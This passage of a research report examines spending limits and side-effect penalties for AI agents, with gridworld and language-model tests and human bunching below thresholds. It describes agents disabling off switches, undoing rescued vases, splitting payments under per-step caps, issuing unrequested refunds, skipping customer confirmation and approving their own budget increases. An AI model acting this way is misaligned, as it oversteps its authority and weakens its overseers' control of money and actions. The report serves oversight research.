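*d*(*s*; *s*′) = average over all states *y* of max(R(*s*′; *y*) − R(*s*; *y*), 0).

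It is the average loss of reachability, with gains ignored.

Earlier methods checked only whether the agent could return to its starting state. The penalty reaches its maximum with the first irreversible action, so an agent that has broken one vase can break a hundred without increasing it. An allocator under such a rule would face the full penalty at the first payment for the facility, and the other eleven payments would add nothing. The relative reachability penalty keeps rising as the agent makes more states unreachable.

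Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, proposed *attainable utility preservation*, which looks at goals instead of states. The designer chooses a set of auxiliary goals, which can be random and need not include anything the designer wants. Let Q*ᵢ*(*s*, *a*) be the reward the agent could expect on goal *i* if it took action *a* now and then pursued that goal as well as possible. With ∅ for doing nothing, the penalty is

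P(*s*, *a*) = Σ*ᵢ* |Q*ᵢ*(*s*, *a*) − Q*ᵢ*(*s*, ∅)|,

and the agent's reward becomes

reward(*s*, *a*) − λ × P(*s*, *a*) / Σ*ᵢ* Q*ᵢ*(*s*, ∅).

Dividing by the second sum makes the penalty a fraction of what the agent could achieve by doing nothing now, and λ sets its weight. Random goals can work because the same losses harm many goals. A company that has spent its cash will find almost any new plan harder to carry out, so a penalty for making random plans harder also protects plans that nobody has thought of yet.

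The penalty counts gains as well as losses because a penalty on losses alone would not discourage an agent from disabling its off switch. If the agent expects its operators to switch it off otherwise, disabling the switch would improve its prospects on almost every goal.

### Choosing what to compare with

Both measures need a baseline to compare the agent's position with. The designer can use the agent's starting state, or the position it would be in if it did nothing at the current step (the *stepwise inaction* baseline).

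Suppose a company has four units of money and each unit lost adds one point to the penalty. In one plan, the allocator makes four separate nonrefundable one-unit payments. In the other, it signs a contract that takes one unit immediately and one at each of the next three steps unless the allocator cancels. The last column adds a simulation, after each step, of what would happen if the allocator did nothing further.

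| Step | Separate payments, compared with the start | Separate payments, compared with doing nothing now | Contract, compared with the start | Contract, compared with doing nothing now | Contract, doing nothing now, with simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 10 | 4 | 10 | 1 | 4 |

If the penalty is measured against the starting state, earlier payments still count when the allocator makes later ones, so the penalty rises from 1 to 4. A rule against any penalty above 2 would stop the third payment. If the penalty is instead measured against doing nothing now, each payment becomes part of the baseline as soon as the allocator makes it. The penalty then stays at 1, so the rule never applies, and spending the company's last unit is penalized no more than spending its first. These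 penalties still add up to 4, so an agent that maximizes its total score is still penalized for spending.

The starting-state total of 10 is also flawed because it counts the first unit at all four steps. An allocator could cut the total to 4 by waiting and making all the payments at the last step. A telescoping penalty, which counts only the increase in exposure at each step, removes that reason to wait.

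The contract shows why designers add a simulation. After signing, the company loses money even if the allocator does nothing, so the stepwise baseline treats the later payments as normal and gives a penalty of only 1. An *inaction rollout* simulates several steps of doing nothing, once from the position after the action and once from the position without it. At step 1, the simulated company that signed loses four units and the one that didn't loses none, so the allocator receives the full penalty of 4 immediately. A two-step simulation would give a penalty of 2.

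The simulation makes no difference to the separate payments, because it assumes that the allocator stops after each one. For the same reason, it would miss the later payments on a half-built facility, which the first payments make more attractive. An inaction rollout catches commitments that continue by themselves, but not later decisions that an earlier step makes likely.

It also gives the allocator no reason to cancel the contract. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) describes the same problem with an agent that has to open its front door to go to the store. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The simulation penalizes the agent for the broken vase when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterwards. Once the door is open, a broken vase is the expected result of doing nothing, so the agent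 gains nothing by closing the door. Attainable utility preservation can even penalize the allocator for canceling the contract. Canceling before the second payment would save three units, and because the penalty counts gains as well as losses, the allocator would receive a penalty of 3.

Krakovna and colleagues recommend comparing the agent's position with where it would be if it had done nothing from the beginning, so that earlier losses still count. Unlike the starting-state baseline, this baseline doesn't count changes the agent didn't cause, such as a rent increase that would have happened anyway.

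Using inaction as the baseline for a penalty assumes that inaction is harmless. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* gives the example of a car on a winding road, where inaction at any moment leads to a crash. Measured against that crash, spilling coffee in the car adds no penalty. For an allocator halfway through a building contract, doing nothing might mean defaulting, and almost any way of finishing could look harmless by comparison.

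### What the gridworld tests favored

The stepwise baseline has nevertheless done well in experiments. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli tested agents in five gridworlds, with at most 20 steps per run. Each gridworld had one side effect for the agent to avoid: pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a person, disabling its off-switch, undoing its own rescue of a vase, or blocking a pallet on its way to a person. The planning agents had perfect models of these worlds and simulated nine steps.

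| Agent | Tests passed, of five | Failed on |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 2 | Crate, person, off-switch |
| Attainable utility, compared with the start | 3 | Off-switch, pallet |
| Attainable utility, compared with never having acted | 4 | Vase |
| Attainable utility, stepwise | 5 | None |
| Relative reachability, compared with never having acted | 3 | Off-switch, vase |

The simulation was important in the off-switch test, where the operators would switch the agent off after two steps unless it disabled the switch. If the penalty looked only one step ahead, an agent with the auxiliary goal of staying on would face a penalty of 1 for disabling the switch, because doing nothing for one step still left time to disable it at the next. Comparing with actual shutdown gives a penalty of 1/(1 − γ), or 250 at the discount factor of 0.996 used in the experiments. A version that learned without simulating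 ahead failed this test.

In the vase test, the agent earned a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it fell and broke. One baseline was what would have happened if the agent had never acted. The vase would have broken in that case, so the agent collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt to return to the baseline. The stepwise baseline avoids this because it penalizes each action only once.

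Each of the five tests has a single side effect, so they can show the harm of continuing to count past actions but not the benefit. A baseline could pass all five and still let losses accumulate. The results are therefore weak evidence for using the stepwise baseline to control irreversible spending.

*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* tested three baselines with several measures, running each combination 20 times. The results point to relative reachability with a discount factor of 1 as a better candidate, since it did well even when the baseline was the agent never having acted. With that factor, a state counts as fully reachable however many steps it takes to get there, so only permanent losses add to the penalty. Taking the vase off the belt was reversible and added no penalty, so the agent had nothing to offset. For an allocator, using this measure with that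 baseline would keep counting irreversible losses from earlier steps without giving it a reason to undo good work.

Its weakness is that it doesn't account for price. If the states describe the company's arrangements but not its bank balance, the old warehouse counts as fully reachable as long as some sum of money would restore it. The exit cost could rise to $600,000 without any penalty. A discount factor below 1 would account for the extra steps needed to go back, but not for their cost.

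### Keeping future tasks possible

Krakovna and colleagues derived a similar penalty from a simpler idea, that side effects matter because people will want other things done in the same place later. Their agent earns extra reward for how quickly it could complete a randomly chosen future task. To keep it from interfering with other people's activities, they compare it with an imaginary agent that has done nothing so far. If the real agent would need *N* steps to complete the future task and the imaginary one *N*′, the reward is

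γ^max(*N*, *N*′).

The agent loses reward if it makes the task slower than it would have been anyway, but gains nothing by making it faster. The researchers proved that, when the outcome of every action is certain, this reward never gives an agent a reason to act except to carry out its current task.

They tested the method in several gridworlds, including a puzzle in which the agent collects coins and can push boxes into places they can't be retrieved from. The table shows the average number of side effects per run.

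| Extra reward | One box | Two boxes and two coins | Three boxes and three coins |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| For being able to return to the start | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| For future tasks, calculated exactly | 0 | 0 | Ran out of memory |
| For future tasks, estimated by a neural network | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

The reward for being able to return was useless here because collecting a coin is irreversible. The agent lost that reward as soon as it collected one, and then had no reason to be careful with the boxes. An allocator that has to make some irreversible purchases would be in the same position. The future-task reward still worked because each stuck box ruled out more tasks.

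In another test, a dish of sushi moved along a belt toward a customer. Without the comparison to the imaginary agent, the neural-network agent interfered with the sushi an average of 0.64 times per run, since a future task might need it. The comparison reduced that average to 0.05.

### Larger environments

*SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced a harder test, a game based on Conway's Game of Life. Cells on a grid live or die depending on their neighbors, and a small disturbance can spread. Agents trained only on the task performed well but caused large side effects.

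Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, tested attainable utility preservation on four SafeLife tasks. They used only one auxiliary goal, which a neural network derived from the agent's random exploration. They scored side effects by comparing the final arrangement of green cells with the one that would have developed without the agent.

In an easy building task, the penalized agent caused 27.8 percent as much damage as the same algorithm without a penalty, and it earned more reward. In a harder version with random changes, it caused 39 percent as much damage and earned 11 percent more reward. The penalty worked less well in a task with more green cells to avoid, where damage was 63 percent as high and reward fell, and in a task that involved removing cells, where damage fell by only a quarter.

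SafeLife comes closer than the one-effect gridworlds to measuring accumulated harm because its score covers the whole run. A stepwise penalty clearly reduced total damage, as expected for an agent trained to maximize its score over many steps. But the penalty neither capped the total nor included a term that rose as damage accumulated, and roughly a quarter to three quarters of the damage remained in these tasks.

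### Learning which steps can be reversed

All of these methods need some way to predict the future. In *There Is No Turning Back*, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2021) had the agent learn from the order of events in its own experience. As *When to Ask for Help* (2022) describes it, a classifier takes two states that occurred close together and estimates whether the change from the first to the second is more likely than the reverse. Broken cups don't become whole again, so the classifier should learn, without labels, that breaking a cup is irreversible. The agent can then avoid actions whose estimated reversibility is too low.

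*Learning to Undo* (2025) criticizes the classifier for comparing only states within a fixed, short period, which means it can miss ways back that take longer. It also criticizes the use of one threshold for every action, because someone has to adjust it for each new environment. A threshold on each action's reversibility is itself a per-step cap, so all twelve steps in the rented facility example could pass it.

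*Learning to Undo* replaces the classifier with a running estimate based on the agent's experience over a chosen number of steps, and adds a way to return to an earlier state after a mistake. That would help a company cancel a draft order, but not recover a payment to a builder who gives no refunds. *When to Ask for Help* uses a reversibility classifier to decide when an agent is probably stuck and needs a person to intervene. For irreversible spending, the agent would have to ask one step earlier, before it pays. More recently, *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026) made reversibility one dimension of a benchmark for agents that learn without environment resets.

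### The missing test and other limits

None of these experiments tested splitting directly by letting an agent choose, under a per-step limit, between one large irreversible action and several small ones that added up to the same loss. A simple version would let an agent buy something for twelve units at once or in twelve payments, and would compare its final exposure under a per-step cap, a stepwise penalty, a penalty measured from the start, and a running budget. Arithmetic already shows which of these controls permit splitting, so the experiment would test how quickly a learning agent finds the opportunity and whether errors in its estimates make the other controls fail too.

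Such errors are likely in purchasing, because the most successful gridworld agents had perfect models and a purchasing agent is unlikely to have one. If a simulator predicts each step correctly 95 percent of the time, and its errors are independent, it gets nine steps in a row right 63 percent of the time, but fifty in a row only 8 percent of the time. Overseers who want to catch slow commitments have to look further ahead, where the predictions are worse. Large state spaces are another obstacle, because exact relative reachability compares every pair of states. A thousand states require a million comparisons, and a SafeLife level has billions of states. Attainable utility preservation avoids comparing pairs, but the agent still has to learn how each action affects its auxiliary goals.

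A stronger penalty can also prevent useful work. In Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli's gridworlds, reaching the goal earned 1 point and ended the run, which made every auxiliary goal impossible. With a penalty weight of λ, the net reward was 1 − λ, so the agent never reached the goal when λ was above 1. In SafeLife, raising the penalty first made the agent more cautious and then made it stop moving, just as an allocator with a penalty that high would buy nothing.

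*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) addresses this by adjusting the penalty weight λ while the agent is running, so designers don't have to guess it in advance. It gives a guarantee on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes, and it lets designers replace the estimates of attainable reward with other scores. But a long-run rate is an average, so if the undesirable outcome is a $600,000 commitment, a company might be unable to afford even one, although the rate is acceptable.

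## Language-model agents under spending limits

Sootla's and Lamb's agents learned to ration a budget during training. A company that deploys a language model usually doesn't train it further, but states the spending limits in writing and adds software that blocks any payment request that breaks them. Several tests in 2026 tried this arrangement with widely used models. They give good evidence that the software can enforce a limit, but much weaker evidence about whether a model would look for a way around one.

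### What three models did after a refusal

In *Insuring Every Action*, Chen (2026) connected language models to a live Postgres database through the toll system described earlier. When the remaining budget doesn't cover an action's price, the software switches to a safer action or leaves the decision to a person.

The models were GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek-V3.1. In one task, the model had to retire a table that looked unused but that other work still depended on. In the other, it had to clear out rows marked as stale, where a mistaken deletion did less damage. Each model attempted each task five times with no limit and five times under each of four combinations of budget and fallback, for a total of 150 runs. Without a limit, every run lost $1,350 on the first task and $700 on the second.

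With a budget of 500 units and a safer action as the fallback, none of the 30 runs caused a loss, though a model call failed in one of them. This result was almost certain in advance because the harmful action in each task required more than 5,000 units, so the budget worked like a per-step cap. With 6,500 units, enough to delete the table, both GPT models deleted it in all five runs. DeepSeek-V3.1 deleted it in two runs and never proposed deleting it in the other three.

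Chen also replayed 360 recorded sequences of actions from the same models under a range of budgets. At 6,250 units, no sequence reached a destructive action and the average loss was $227. At 6,500 units, 53 percent did and the average loss was $947, compared with about $1,075 with no budget. A 4 percent increase in the budget therefore brought back most of the loss. Overseers who set only a total budget need to check whether it is large enough to allow the single most harmful action, or also cap each step.

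The panel also measured persistence. The table gives the average number of further priced actions each model proposed after its first refusal, with a budget of 500 units.

| Model | Retiring the table | Clearing stale rows |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 1.0 | 2.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 2.0 | 1.2 |

The order reverses between the tasks, and each figure comes from only five runs, so none of the three is clearly the most persistent. The count also doesn't distinguish between repeated, reworded and smaller requests, so it can't show whether a model was splitting. Persistence still matters because each further proposal might be one that the software prices too low.

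### Ten coupons in place of one refund

Chen looked for such pricing gaps with scripted examples, not with the live models. In the first version of the contract, small payments were free, and an allowance of this kind works as a per-step cap. A $500 refund carried a charge of 675 units, so a budget of 500 blocked it. Ten $50 coupons carried no charge because each was small enough to be free, and the full $500 went out.

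The revised contract adds up what one merchant pays one customer within a rolling window. If *E* is that total in dollars, the charge is

Φ(*E*) = 1.5 × max(*E* − 50, 0),

which gives 1.5 × 450 = 675 for $500, whether the money leaves as one refund or as ten coupons. Equal charges do not stop the coupons from starting, though. The first is free and each later one costs 75 units, so a budget of 500 would cover seven coupons, or $350, before the software refused the eighth. Chen therefore has the software price the whole bundle before it releases any part. Since 675 is more than 500, no coupon goes out.

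That last step requires the software to detect, at the first coupon, that nine more are coming. Chen's example supplied all ten as a set. If an agent asked for them one at a time over a week, the software could use only the running total, and the $350 would be gone. The boundary also leaves a gap, because each new customer gets another free $50. A hundred customers could receive $5,000 without using any of the budget, which may suit a refund desk but would not suit a purchasing department that pays many small suppliers.

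In another example, the software counted a command to delete a table as 230 units instead of 1,000 because it came through a general-purpose tool, and allowed it to run. The revised software reads the command itself and ignores the tool's name.

### A refund within the limit that nobody asked for

A model can also obey a limit on amount and still do the wrong thing. *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Stettler, Girardet and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which agents received a request for an immediate $1,200 refund to a business customer, when their role allowed at most $500 per call. The correct response was to refund nothing and pass the case to someone with more authority. Six models received the request ten times each under four arrangements.

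| Arrangement | Correct runs, of 60 | Did software enforce the $500 limit? |
|---|---|---|
| One agent with every tool | 3 | No |
| A coordinator with four specialist agents | 57 | No |
| A coordinator with only the support specialist | 54 | No |
| Skilder, which releases tools by role | 48 | Yes |

When one agent had every tool and no limit blocking it, it issued a refund in 54 of the 60 runs. Skilder enforced the limit in every run, but nine runs ended with a $500 refund that nobody had requested, seven from Qwen 3.5 and two from Ministral 3. Six more such refunds occurred under the third arrangement, four of them from Claude Opus 4.7, so the behavior was not confined to cheaper models.

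Those refunds pass any check on the size of a payment. But the customer had not agreed to take $500 instead of $1,200, and whoever should have decided on the whole claim can now decide only on the remaining $700. If that person would have refused the claim, the company has lost $500. Two more calls, for $500 and $200, would have completed the refund without breaking the per-call limit. Stettler and colleagues count nine refunds in Skilder's nine runs, so apparently none of those agents made a second payment, but an agent that pays what it can toward a sum it may not approve has still made the first payment of a split.

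A running total for each customer would catch the later payments but not the first. Stettler and colleagues suggest requiring a record that the customer has accepted the smaller sum or that a manager has approved it. They tested a similar rule in another scenario, where company policy allowed a refund only after the agent had opened a ticket, offered an extension and then offered a service credit. Without enforcement, agents paid too early in 5 to 18 of every 30 runs, depending on the arrangement. When software enforced the order, none of 60 runs contained an early refund. The software blocked an attempt in 20 of those runs, and in 14 of those 20 the agent then completed the missing steps and made a valid refund. Stettler and colleagues work for the company that makes Skilder, and their tests used a simulated version of its controls.

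Checking only the final result can miss changes made without the customer's confirmation. In tests of *Concordat* on airline customer service, simulated customers who were first asked for confirmation told the agent to hurry up but didn't say yes. Ordinary agents built on Claude Haiku 5.5 changed bookings without a yes in 29 of 128 runs. In the first batch, 8 of the 13 tasks with such a change still received full marks, because the booking ended up as the customer wanted. *Concordat* withheld the booking tools until the customer said yes and allowed no such changes. However, the same test for a yes both controlled the tools and scored the result. When customers cooperated, the ordinary agents followed the written rule to get confirmation every time, so a trial without pressure would have made the rule look sufficient.

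### Fourteen models and a list of approved recipients

The largest payment test hardly covers cumulative limits. In *APort Vault*, Uchibeke (2026) took 4,371 messages that people had written in a public contest to trick a payment agent and replayed them to fourteen models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. Under the three policies that restricted recipients, the models paid a forbidden recipient in 140 of 76,842 runs without software checks, and in none of 69,297 runs when software checked every transfer.

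One of those policies combined a $500 limit per payment with a daily cap, but the models rarely requested payments under it. They did so in 13 of 15,969 runs without the check and made six requests with the check. Across the three policies, the software refused 187 transfers, 148 because of the recipient and 13 because of a limit. Twelve payments to an approved builder would have passed the recipient check. Uchibeke, who founded the company that develops the software, also says the contest underrepresents attacks that use sequences of actions.

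Some of the findings do apply to running totals. Another policy allowed no payments, but its instructions told the model to call the payment tool anyway. Its 4,960 runs produced 9,385 refused requests. Models often try again after a refusal, as they did for Chen. In another group of attacks, people pasted in a fake receipt stating that the recipient had already passed verification. These attacks account for 112 of the 140 forbidden payments, and none got past the software, which checked the actual recipient and ignored the conversation. A spending ledger should likewise take its figures from the transactions, because anyone can falsely write in the conversation that a manager has approved the rest.

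### Has a model split a payment on its own?

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* that software checking each action against fixed rules stopped every attempt by agents instructed to split transfers. Because the agents were following instructions, this is evidence about the software, not about whether agents tend to split payments on their own.

Web searches found no case of unprompted splitting from 2025 or 2026 in system cards (developers' reports of tests on their models), business simulations or incident reports. Such searches can easily miss a passage deep inside a long document, so a case may still exist. The unrequested $500 refunds come closest among the tests above.

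Many experiments also give a model no reason to split purchases. Splitting helps only when payments below a certain size go unreviewed. When Anthropic had AI agents run a small shop, the chief executive agent, Seymour Cash, told the shopkeeper agent, Claudius, that all financial decisions needed approval. Claudius would have gained nothing by dividing a purchase, because small payments needed approval too.

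A direct test would be easy to build. Researchers could give an agent a task that requires a $1,200 purchase from a seller who accepts installments, with and without a $500 limit per call, and count the payments. They could also vary whether the instructions explain that the limit is meant to send large purchases to a person. If agents stopped splitting once they had that explanation, clearer instructions would solve much of the problem. In runs where the software first refused the full sum, the researchers could check whether later requests added up to it. Chen's records keep every proposal and may already hold an example, since a model can easily divide a deletion of stale rows into batches.

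### Models as judges of further spending

Ramp, which sells corporate cards and expense software, let coding agents decide whether to increase their own budgets of tokens, the units of text that model providers charge for. The agents approved increases 97 percent of the time when approval was the default and 79 percent of the time when the instructions presented the two choices neutrally. Ramp points out that models tend to judge their own earlier work leniently, and that an agent told to finish a task has no incentive to stop early. It moved the decision to a separate approver.

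Separating approval from spending helps less if the approver and the spender have the same goal. Seymour Cash, who had to approve the shop's financial decisions, also had a revenue target of $15,000.

A model may also favor a project because money has already been spent on it. *CogBias* (2026) cites a 2024 finding by Malberg and colleagues that language models recommend continuing failing projects when the prompt mentions past spending, even if stopping has the higher expected value. This bias differs from the completion problem described earlier, in which finishing really had become the better choice, but it can lead to that problem. A reviewer with the bias might approve early payments that a sensible reviewer would refuse, until finishing does become the better choice.

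*Getting out of the Big-Muddy* (2025), a study of escalation of commitment in language models, lists explanations researchers have given for it in people, including the money already spent, the feeling that a project is nearly complete, and responsibility for the original choice. All of them would apply to a model reviewing a facility it has half paid for. If the bias comes from the mention of past spending, overseers could show the model only the remaining cost and the value of the finished facility. But a reviewer that never sees the earlier payments can't notice that someone has split the purchase. It would be safer to have ordinary software track the total and ask the model only whether the finished facility would be worth the remaining cost.

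### Limits on cards, payment protocols and API accounts

Companies can already buy several kinds of spending limit for AI agents. They differ mainly in what they add together.

| Control | What it adds together | Period | Agents covered | When it acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual card | Charges to one card | One purchase for a single-use card, otherwise as set | Any agent using the card | Before the charge |
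| x402 payment | Nothing, since each request is a separate payment | None | One agent at a time | Only if the wallet has its own limit |
| Machine Payments Protocol session | Payments within one session | The session | The agent that opened it | Before, because the money goes into escrow first |
| Monthly cap on an API key | Model calls made with that key | A month | All agents sharing the key | Often after the spending |
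| LiteLLM, Portkey or Cloudflare gateway | Calls by key, user, team or project, depending on the product | As set | All agents sharing that key or group | Before the next call |
| TokenOps | All model calls in one task | The task | All agents working on it | Before the next call |
| Ellipsis | Spending by session, agent, developer and account | A session, and the trailing day, week and month | All agents in the account | During the session |

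The virtual cards come from the issuer Privacy. Its post *How to Safely Give OpenClaw (or Any AI Agent) Spending Power* (2026) says that Privacy declines any charge over a card's limit and can lock a card to one merchant. A locked card helps against splitting because all twelve payments to a builder would count toward the same limit. However, Anthropic's *Privacy.com* page, which describes a connection between the cards and the Claude models, lists tools for creating cards and changing their spending limits. An agent with those tools could open a new card for each payment or raise the limit. To prevent this, the company would have to withhold both tools or cap the account that funds all the cards.

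Payment protocols mostly do not track an agent's total spending. *SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how x402 lets a website answer an agent's request with a price, which the agent pays before asking again. This exchange does not refer to earlier payments, so the wallet has to keep any total. The Machine Payments Protocol, from the payment company Stripe and the blockchain Tempo, also offers sessions, in which an agent puts money in escrow and then draws on it with signed vouchers. The escrow should limit spending within a session, but not the number of sessions an agent opens. AESP, described earlier, keeps rolling totals, but separately for each agent and asset.

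Spending on model calls is irreversible, since nobody can return used tokens. In a 2026 post about its TokenOps software, Microsoft argues that a monthly cap on an API key acts too late, because the total is often known only after an expensive task has finished. Gateways can refuse a call in time, but they generally track spending by key or team, and one task may use several keys. Microsoft's comparison favors its own product, and the post's reference list mentions budgets for agent sessions in LiteLLM, so the difference between TokenOps and gateways may be smaller than Microsoft suggests.

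TokenOps tags every call with the task it belongs to and checks the task's total spending before the next call. In 27 trials, the average cost fell from $0.068 to $0.014, and the number that finished within the cap rose from 18 to 26. By default, though, each process reads a local copy of the total and updates the shared one just after the call, so two agents could both spend the same remaining money. A stricter setting checks the shared ledger first, which adds a short delay that is worth accepting for purchases a company can't reverse.

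Ellipsis's *The bill cannot surprise you*, a page about its platform for coding agents, describes the widest set of totals. Account limits are on by default, and every limit covers a trailing window instead of resetting on a calendar date, which prevents the midnight burst described earlier. These are the vendor's own claims, and the limits cover only spending on its platform.

All of these controls count money as it is charged, not residual loss, so they miss most of a ten-year contract with annual invoices and all of a lapsed warehouse lease. An approval also covers more than the amount. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Put Corporate Card Spending Rules to the Test* (2026) describes a company that approves a renewal with a named supplier. If the agent buys from a cheaper seller instead, the purchase is within the card's limit but outside what the company approved.

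### Dividing an allowance between agents

An agent that can hand work to others needs a rule for sharing its allowance. Microsoft had no such rule when a research agent passed its findings to a second agent that wrote the summary. The task had a $2 cap, but each agent kept its own count from zero, so together they could have spent $4 while passing every check. Microsoft moved the count into one shared ledger, which now blocks the second agent's next call if it could cost more than what remains.

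*Concordat* divides the allowance instead. Suppose a parent agent with $100,000 gives a child agent $30,000. The parent keeps $70,000, and if the child delegates in turn, the money comes out of its $30,000. The agents don't have to check a shared ledger before each payment, but a parent that needs more money can't use what it gave to a child, even if the child isn't spending it.

The fault mentioned earlier, that *Concordat*'s version 0.0.3 accepted negative amounts, shows why subtraction alone is not enough. If the parent gave the child −$50,000, the parent would have

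$100,000 − (−$50,000) = $150,000

and the child would have −$50,000. The two figures still add up to $100,000, so an auditor who checked only the sum would find nothing wrong. But the parent can now spend $50,000 more than anyone approved, and it could repeat the trick with another child. In that version, the debt wouldn't even have stopped the child from spending, because the software ignored an exhausted dollar budget. Version 0.0.4 requires every amount to be finite and zero or more. The parent must also have at least as much as it gives away, or the same problem would arise in reverse, with the parent in debt and the child holding the excess.

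*Concordat* tracks an agent's allowance of tokens, tool uses and dollars. If a parent agent has a limit on any of these, its child must have one too. Otherwise, a parent with $100,000 could create a child whose budget limited only tokens, and that child could make purchases with no dollar limit. The corrected version also stops agents that have run out of dollars, but it has no data on model prices, so the dollar balance falls only when the company's own program reports a cost.

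When the child agent finishes, its unused money can go back to the parent, but only after the child can no longer spend it. If it is still unclear whether one of the child's payments went through, the software should hold that sum back, as Zhu and Wang's protocol does. Every child can keep the full $50,000 per-step cap, because its allowance limits how often it can spend that much.

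## Contracts, deposits and mergers just below legal thresholds

No published test seems to have caught a language model splitting a payment unprompted, but there are decades of records of how people behave under size limits. Many laws impose an extra duty only above a certain amount. A public body must hold an open competition for a large contract, companies must notify the authorities before completing a large merger, and a bank must report a large cash deposit. If people arrange their affairs to avoid these duties, the records will contain more cases just below the threshold than would otherwise be expected.

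### Measuring a pile-up

Economists call such a pile-up *bunching*. To measure it, they estimate how many cases of each size there would have been without the rule and compare that estimate with the actual number.

Suppose a company requires a second signature on purchases above $50,000. Its staff make about 100 purchases in each $5,000 band from $20,000 to $45,000, and again from $65,000 to $90,000. A smooth curve through those bands predicts about 100 purchases in each band from $45,000 to $65,000. Staff actually make 160 purchases between $45,000 and $50,000, then 70, 80 and 90 in the next three bands. The excess below the threshold is 60, and the shortfall above it is 30 + 20 + 10, which is also 60.

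The result depends on the curve. Sellers like round prices, so purchases might cluster at $50,000 even without a signature requirement. Records from before the rule began, or from after the threshold moved, give a better comparison. A cluster caused by the rule, unlike one caused by round prices, should appear when the rule begins and move when the threshold does.

Several kinds of behavior can produce the same cluster just below a threshold. The table shows three ways a buyer could keep a $90,000 purchase under the $50,000 threshold, and one buyer who has no reason to avoid it.

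| Behavior | What the buyer does | Effect on the number of contracts | Effect on recorded spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting | Signs two contracts for $45,000 each | One more | None |
| Shrinking | Buys a smaller version for $49,000 | None | $41,000 less |
| Mispricing | Signs for $49,000 and adds $41,000 by amendment | None | $41,000 less until the amendment |
| Honest choice | Buys the $49,000 version it wanted all along | None | None |

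If buyers split purchases in half, each missing contract of about $90,000 should produce two extra ones of about $45,000. In the company's records, the missing purchases would have cost only slightly more than $50,000, and there is one extra purchase for each missing one, so shrinking or mispricing is more likely. But a buyer can also split $55,000 into $49,000 and $6,000, which leaves a gap in the same place, so someone has to read the contracts to tell which happened.

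### Who avoids open competition for public contracts

A Czech reform let public bodies choose which firms to invite to compete for contracts below certain values. Palguta and Pertold's *Manipulation of Procurement Contracts* (2017) compared the distribution of contract values before and after the reform. Afterward, contracts for construction and services bunched just below the new thresholds, as did contracts for goods to a lesser degree. The manipulated contracts were three times as likely to go to anonymous firms, which can hide their owners. This suggests corruption but does not prove it, since an honest official has little reason to prefer a firm whose owners are unknown.

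This finding also undermines a common way of evaluating such rules. Researchers often compare cases just above a threshold with cases just below it, assuming the two groups are otherwise alike. Palguta and Pertold point out that this assumption fails when buyers choose which side of the threshold to be on. A simple comparison would then mix the effect of the rule with the traits of the buyers who avoided it.

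In Hungary, another reform gave officials more discretion over contracts below a certain value. Szucs (2024), in *Discretion and Favoritism in Public Procurement*, found a sharp jump in the number of contracts at that value, which indicates that buyers adjusted contract values to avoid auctions. Szucs used the reform and a model of buyers' decisions to separate the effect of discretion from the choice to seek it. Discretion raised prices, led buyers to choose less productive contractors, and benefited firms with political connections.

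Evidence from the United States suggests the opposite. The federal government awarded $835 billion in contracts in 2018, according to BSE Focus' *Towards optimal regulation in public contracting*. Officials can use a simplified procedure for contracts below a threshold but must follow a longer, more complex one above it. Carril (2021), in *Rules versus discretion in public procurement*, used a change in the threshold to study its effects. Contracts bunched at the threshold, and the extra scrutiny above it changed the size of some purchases and discouraged others. Yet contracts that received more scrutiny performed worse after they were awarded.

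In *Procurement with Manipulation*, Coviello, Guglielmo and colleagues also found substantial bunching below the thresholds that limit discretion in Italian public works, but only in administrations led by appointed rather than elected officials. Manipulation mostly reduced delays and cost overruns, although fewer firms bid. In a VoxEU column, the researchers suggest that getting around very strict rules might improve results but also create more room for abuse.

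Differences between countries don't fully explain the disagreement either. Celis Galvez, Titl and Schotanus (2025) studied Czech construction contracts around further changes to the thresholds in 2012 and 2016. Contracts clustered just below the thresholds both before and after the changes, and limiting discretion lowered final prices.

These studies are strong evidence that buyers respond to thresholds, but they don't establish whether avoiding a threshold is generally harmful. The harm probably depends on how burdensome the formal procedure is and how officials use the freedom they gain by avoiding it. An overseer who finds many of an allocator's purchases at $49,000 should check how those purchases turned out before tightening the cap. The studies are weaker evidence about splitting, since a contract's value can be manipulated in any of the ways in the first three rows of the table. Even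 a contract that finishes on time at a good price can be part of a larger commitment that nobody would have approved.

Auditors of government purchase cards look for splitting more directly. United States officials use these cards for purchases small enough to fall under a limit below which competing offers aren't required, and federal buying rules forbid them to split a larger purchase to stay under that limit. An auditor groups the charges by cardholder, supplier and date, then flags groups in which each charge is below the limit but the total is above it. With a $10,000 limit, two $6,000 charges to the same furniture dealer in one week would be flagged.

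The search finds cases to examine but doesn't prove evasion. An office may have ordered desks on Monday, then ordered more on Thursday after learning that four more people were joining. The auditor has to find out whether the official knew the full requirement when placing the first order. The search also misses officials who use two suppliers or ask a colleague to place the second order, because it puts those charges in separate groups.

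### Mergers too small to report

Companies planning a large merger in the United States must notify the antitrust authorities and wait before completing it. Small mergers are exempt from this requirement but can still be illegal. The authorities may never hear of an exempt merger, or may hear of it only after the companies have combined their staff and closed duplicate sites, when separating them is much harder. *Stealth Mergers* (2024) explains that the exemption is based on the assumption that small deals seldom threaten competition. If that is true, the exemption saves companies and regulators time and money.

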